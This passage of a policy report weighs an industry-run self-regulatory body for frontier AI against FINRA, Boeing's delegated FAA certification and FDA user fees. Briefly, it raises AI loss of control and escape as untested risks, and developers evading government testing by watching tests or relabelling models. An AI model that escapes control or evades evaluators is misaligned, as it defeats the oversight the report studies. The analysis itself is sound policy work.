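Developers could set up an industry-run regulator without Congress, but they would risk breaking competition law. A court may treat an agreement between rivals to delay a product as an illegal restraint of trade, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on this kind of private governance. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement, which would protect the companies from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the agreed standards. That might persuade a developer with large federal contracts to comply, but the regulator would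 have little power over developers without them.

### The limit on private lawmaking

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help to regulate as long as it remains subordinate to public officials, but it can't make law on its own for people who never agreed to obey it. The Supreme Court established this limit in 1936, when it struck down a statute that let a majority of coal producers fix wages and working hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a new coal law that let producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a government commission.

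In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah that charged customers a fee of $5,000 a month. Alpine appealed within FINRA. The next year, FINRA accused the firm of defying the panel's cease-and-desist order and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not use the faster procedure to expel a member before the SEC reviewed the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion, so FINRA continues to write rules and fine its members.

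A similar dispute arose over horse racing. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety, supervised by the FTC. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to change them. The same court then accepted the rulemaking, but in 2024 it objected to the enforcement because the private authority decided whom to investigate and sue. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts without settling it. In August 2026 the Cato Institute still treated the constitutional objections as a serious problem for new bodies of this kind.

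If courts follow the Fifth Circuit's first ruling, an AI body modelled on NERC would be vulnerable to legal challenge, because its supervising agency could not edit the rules. The Alpine ruling matters more for emergencies, because an SRO that found a dangerous model could not safely assume it had the power to bar the developer from the market by itself. A court might allow a temporary suspension, since it is less severe than expulsion. But Congress could avoid the question by letting the SRO's staff investigate and having an agency official sign the order, on the same day if necessary.

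The Cato Institute concludes that each safeguard that makes a private regulator constitutional also adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. It proposes several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would test models and set technical standards, while the government would make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or block a release.

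Splitting the work this way would suit narrow products better than general-purpose models, whose developers would need to satisfy several bodies at once. No existing agency is obviously responsible for loss of control over an AI agent. Competing evaluators might also attract customers by being lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did with savings banks. The Cato Institute recognises this danger and would have CAISI set a minimum standard for all evaluators.

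### Capture and industry money

The largest developers would help write an SRO's rules and could use that position to weaken them or turn them against rivals. Thomas replies that every form of regulation risks capture. He argues that technology companies already lobby in private, and that an SRO would move much of that influence into a public procedure where others could comment. An independent majority on the board would also help, provided it stays independent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that public members can acquire new conflicts of interest over time, so the board's priorities may shift even if the number of public members doesn't change.

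Under Thomas's method for choosing independent governors, a candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones. This might produce governors whom the industry respects, but on a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three people from AI companies could block any critic they disliked.

The argument for industry funding is that Congress seldom provides enough money. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the federal testing centre's annual budget of about $10 million would pay for only ten. But a regulator that depends on a few companies for money has reason to please them, much like a rating agency paid by the companies whose bonds it rates. Thomas's levy on computing power would spread the cost more widely, and the statute would set upper and lower limits on it so that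 nobody could underfund the regulator. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that computing power, so some of the same companies would still collect the levy.

Nguyen and colleagues would instead let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the people who define what "safe" means. Independent institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would also sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than a balanced board does, but someone outside the industry would have to keep paying for the standards.

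The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published two essays in September expressing doubt that better design is enough. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that an SRO could do part of the work but never all of it. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, rejects industry self-regulation and wants public oversight that includes workers and civil society. An SRO limited to catastrophic risk would leave out many of their concerns, including jobs. That is a reason to keep other regulators, which could continue to work alongside a narrow SRO unless Congress also used the new statute to override their powers.

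### Secret findings

An AI regulator would receive kinds of sensitive information that stockbrokers' inspectors do not. A report on how a model helped to design a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. These are good reasons for some secrecy, and Google also cites the need to protect trade secrets. But confidential reports would also hide weak enforcement and embarrassing failures. As a private body, an SRO would normally fall outside the freedom of information law that covers federal agencies.

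Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: a public rating, detailed findings for the developer, and classified information about dangerous capabilities. They want the levels fixed before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. The public could then learn that a model had failed a biological test without learning how. The SRO could also publish how many violations it had found, how long each took to fix and what penalty followed. Google's framework would provide none of this. It would also let companies correct problems before a report became final, so even the FARO might lack a full record of them.

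### A dozen members and the companies outside

FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 members without much effect on the others. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each rich and politically powerful. If they paid equal shares, expelling one would cost the regulator about 8% of its income. He counters that a small group is easier to watch, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of firms, and that rivals would want the rules enforced against each other. That may be true when one company's shortcut takes customers from another, but a dozen companies that meet regularly could also tacitly agree not to push for enforcement against each other.

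Nuclear power gives some reason to think an industry-run regulator could work. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators set up a body to inspect one another, with no agency supervising it. They had a strong motive, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. AI developers may fear a catastrophe for the same reason, but they compete for customers far more directly than nuclear plants do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept its own inspectors and its power to close a plant.

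A complex certification process would be harder for newcomers, since established developers already have the lawyers and security teams to handle it, as Axios notes. Thomas replies that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier.

Thomas's reply works only while good models remain expensive. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. An American start-up with a similar model could stay below a threshold based on computing power, but under Hassabis's benchmarks it would have to join the SRO as soon as its model scored well enough. That would be right if the model were dangerous, but a compulsory review of up to 30 days would burden a small company proportionately more than Google. The SRO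 could reduce the burden by charging small members less and testing their models first.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need separate treatment because their makers may be abroad or have no reason to cooperate. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency test them at public expense and keep a list of those that pass. American companies could offer an open-weight model only if it was on the list, and would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. Foreign developers would have to meet the rules without a vote on them. He keeps these decisions away from the SRO, whose members would otherwise be judging free alternatives to their own products.

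## Aircraft and medicines: regulators that depend on the firms they check

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have strong statutory powers that AI testers in Britain and the United States lack, but both agencies depend on the firms they regulate. The FAA can ground aircraft, a power that an industry-run AI body might not have, yet most of the people who check new aircraft for the agency work for the manufacturers. The FDA checks new medicines with its own staff, but drug companies pay for much of that work.

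### Why Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

Before airlines can use a new model of aircraft, the FAA must certify that its design meets the safety rules. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A federal statute lets the FAA delegate both tasks to qualified private individuals, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), delegation helps the FAA do more with a limited staff and use what manufacturers know about their own products.

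In 2005 the FAA expanded this system to let a large manufacturer run a whole unit of people who act for the FAA but are paid by the company. Boeing called them authorised representatives. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2012 that the change had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who act for it. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

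The FAA could not easily do this work itself. The airline blog View from the Wing estimates in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) that the agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep the work on anything new or critical to safety. But officials depended on Boeing to tell them which parts of an aircraft were new or critical to safety.

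### What the FAA was not told about MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

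The House committee's investigators traced what Boeing's staff knew and how much of it reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew of the test told the agency |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan told the agency |
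| 2015–2016 | Representatives raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The concerns raised in 2016 did not reach the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later, officials who knew nothing of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, so the simulator result should have prompted a serious review.

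Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the delegated tasks included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. In March 2019, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

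Boeing's representatives often broke no rule by keeping quiet, because nothing required them to pass such information on. They also had reasons not to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

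### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee's report blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's poor oversight. Its best evidence concerns other parts of Boeing's aircraft. FAA engineers objected to the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and to changes in the 787's lightning protection, but their managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. These cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than most accusations of capture in AI policy, because investigators could identify a safety judgment, the company that wanted it changed and the officials who changed it.

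The MCAS case fits that standard less well, because FAA officials could hardly have given way to Boeing over a danger they did not understand. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had known the details. Also, only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report. In January 2020, outside experts appointed by the transportation secretary had defended delegation as appropriate and effective.

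The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which suggests that the process itself was at fault. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the inspector general wanted changes beyond those the agency had already made.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had also inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were meant to show that the repaired aircraft was safe and to replace the pre-crash assumption about reaction times, which had proved wrong.

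### The 2020 reform and four missing bolts

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person who joins a manufacturer's certification unit and assign advisers to the unit's members. Managers may not interfere with the unit's work or stop its members from talking to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

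These changes closely address the MCAS failure, but a company can still pressure its employees. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

Congress soon relaxed another part of the Act, which had required modern crew-alerting systems on airliners certified after December 2022. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Boeing lobbied for more time, and Congress exempted both versions that December in return for other safety improvements.

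On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it. The failure was in production rather than design, so most of the 2020 reforms did not address it.

The Alaska Airlines accident was also not a failure of delegated certification. The FAA (2026) says it took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that it did so after the accident. By the FAA's dates, its own inspectors certified the aircraft a few months before the panel came off. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft could not see the missing bolts behind the cabin wall.

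DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's methods for detecting and resolving production problems at Boeing were not effective. The FAA capped production of the MAX after the accident. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations (Fortune, 2025). That is about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The production cap was a much stronger penalty because it limited how many aircraft Boeing could sell.

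From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA reported that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft again. This comparison gave the FAA a better basis for its decision than it had in 2023, when, according to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the agency had tried to return the power without objective criteria. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results. The comparison also can't reveal faults that both sets of inspectors would miss.

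The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time earlier in the manufacturing process, where they might have noticed the missing bolts. But they may struggle to find that time. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) quotes testimony from March that the agency lacked the inspectors to complete all its required safety inspections and sometimes did them by video.

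### How drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews

The FDA decides whether to approve new medicines itself rather than delegating those decisions to drug companies. Since 1962, a company has had to show that a new medicine is both safe and effective before selling it, and the FDA can refuse an application that doesn't show this. By the 1980s, companies and patients were complaining that reviews took too long. In 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the agency charge companies for reviews, and the FDA promised to meet performance targets in return.

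Fees now cover a little under half of the FDA's total budget and roughly two-thirds of its spending on human medicines, according to the agency's figures from recent years. In the financial year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data.

The FDA's power to collect these fees expires every five years. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that, to renew it, agency officials first negotiate the fees and targets with industry representatives. They then publish the result for comment and send it to Congress, which passes a law to put it into effect. Officials also consult patient groups and other outsiders, but don't negotiate with them. Congress regards the law as must-pass because the agency would otherwise lose the fees that pay many of its reviewers.

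For most new drugs, the FDA's main target is to decide 90% of standard applications within about 12 months of submission and 90% of priority applications within about eight. It can meet a target by refusing a drug, so a company's money does not guarantee approval, or as the consultant Steven Grossman put it in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, "It does not buy yes." Unlike most regulated industries, though, the drug industry has a formal say in how quickly its regulator works.

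Industry fees also influenced which work the FDA could afford, because the 1992 law let the agency spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress loosened that limit in 2002 and removed most of it in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx over heart attacks and strokes.

### The current negotiation

The next agreement would cover October 2027 to September 2032. *PDUFA VIII Negotiators Reach 'Impasse' On America First Proposal* (Gingery, 2026) reported in March that the two sides could not agree on a Trump administration proposal. They later reached a deal, which the FDA published on 14 August. It offers companies lower fees as an incentive to run clinical trials in the United States, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

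Reviewers can judge whether a drug works from trials run outside the United States, so the administration is using the review budget for industrial policy, much as the EU AI Office combines enforcement with promoting AI. An agency that depends on fees can therefore face pressure from both the government and the industry in the same negotiation.

Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) describes the deal as the first in 30 years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before, with less hiring. Public comments closed on 16 October. The FDA must send Congress its recommendations by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), and the current law expires on 30 September 2027.

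### Drugs approved just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) examined whether the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety. It found that after the fee system began, approvals bunched in the weeks before deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

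| Problem after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If companies withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. The confidence intervals are very wide because companies withdraw few drugs, so the true effect could be small or very large.

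FDA staff challenged the results in a letter to the same journal, saying that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the differences were not statistically significant in the agency's own data. Moving even a few withdrawn drugs from one group to the other could change the result. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. They suggested that the deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion.

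The studies can't fully establish that haste caused the problems, because drugs were not randomly assigned to deadlines. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. But the comparison group included drugs approved after a missed deadline, and some of those were presumably among the most difficult, which weakens this explanation.

### What the fees bought

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) argues for fees. It reports that in 1992 the average review took more than 29 months, and 70% of new medicines were approved in another country first. The median review now takes 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones, and the United States is first to approve about 70% of new medicines. The Chamber represents businesses, including drug companies, and it compares an average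 with a median, which exaggerates the change if a few reviews took very long. But the improvement is too large to be explained by that comparison alone, and the fees paid for many more reviewers.

Slow reviews also harm patients, who may die waiting for a drug that works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much each drug helped, but they make it hard to argue that the FDA should have returned to slow reviews.

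As a safeguard, Congress also required that fees supplement public funding rather than replace it. The FDA can collect them only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum.

### What AI testers could borrow

American AI testing already relies on developers in similar ways. Anthropic has promised to give government testers staff, computing power and test methods, and OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington while officials tested GPT-5.6.

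Boeing's experience suggests that officials should choose which of a developer's employees work with them. Those employees should be legally required to report dangers and protected from retaliation, since a right to speak up is of limited use to someone whose manager decides their pay. The duty should also cover bad results from before the official tests began, because Boeing's 2012 simulator test was more relevant to the FAA than most of the paperwork the agency received.

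Officials should also decide for themselves what counts as new. A developer could describe a model as an update to an existing product even if it can now act on its own for days, just as Boeing's staff planned to present MCAS as part of an older system. If calling a model an update means it gets less testing, the developer has a reason to do so. A regulator could instead run a short set of standard tests on every update and do a full review whenever the results changed sharply.

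Borrowing computing power from a developer creates two other problems. The developer may be able to see which tests officials run, and it can withdraw the computers after an unwelcome result. The EU's rules address the first problem by letting officials make a provider switch off its logs. A regulator could avoid the second by renting computers from another company, if it had the money.

Fees from AI developers could fund their regulator, but it would be risky to copy the FDA, which negotiates its fees with drug companies every five years. Hundreds of drug companies pay the FDA, while a handful of AI developers would pay most of an AI regulator's fees and could bargain as a group. A legislature could reduce their leverage by writing the fee formula into a statute that doesn't expire and by setting the review times itself. Compulsory fees, which New York's AI office already charges, would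 still be safer than letting a developer choose its own auditor or regulator.

What happens when time runs out is just as important. If the FDA misses a target, the company still can't sell the drug. Under a voluntary arrangement that gives officials 30 days with a model, the developer can release it on day 31 even if they haven't finished testing. Testers who find something worrying on day 28 would have even more reason to hurry than the FDA's reviewers. The proposed FDA agreement would let the agency extend a deadline once in some cases where an inspection finds problems at a factory. An AI statute could allow a similar extension when testers have a serious unanswered question.

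### Established tests for aircraft and medicines

The comparison with AI is weakest on test methods. Aircraft engineers must show that a failure likely to destroy a large airliner is extremely improbable, which usually means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Drug companies normally test a medicine against a placebo or an existing treatment in randomised trials, and FDA reviewers can reanalyse individual patients' data. Officials who doubt a company's conclusion can therefore check it against a standard the company did not invent.

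The FAA failed to catch a wrong assumption about pilots' reactions despite decades of established methods. AI testers have no comparable standard for how likely a model is to escape control or help someone build a weapon. If a developer's staff design the test, run it and decide what a bad score means, officials working beside them may learn a lot about the model but still have no independent way to judge the result. Dependence on the company is therefore more dangerous in AI than in aviation.

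AI testers have one advantage over the FDA, which can't repeat a trial of thousands of patients to check a company's result, and the FAA, which can't build its own airliner. A government team with a copy of the model and enough computing power could rerun many of a developer's tests within days, then change the questions to see whether the results hold.
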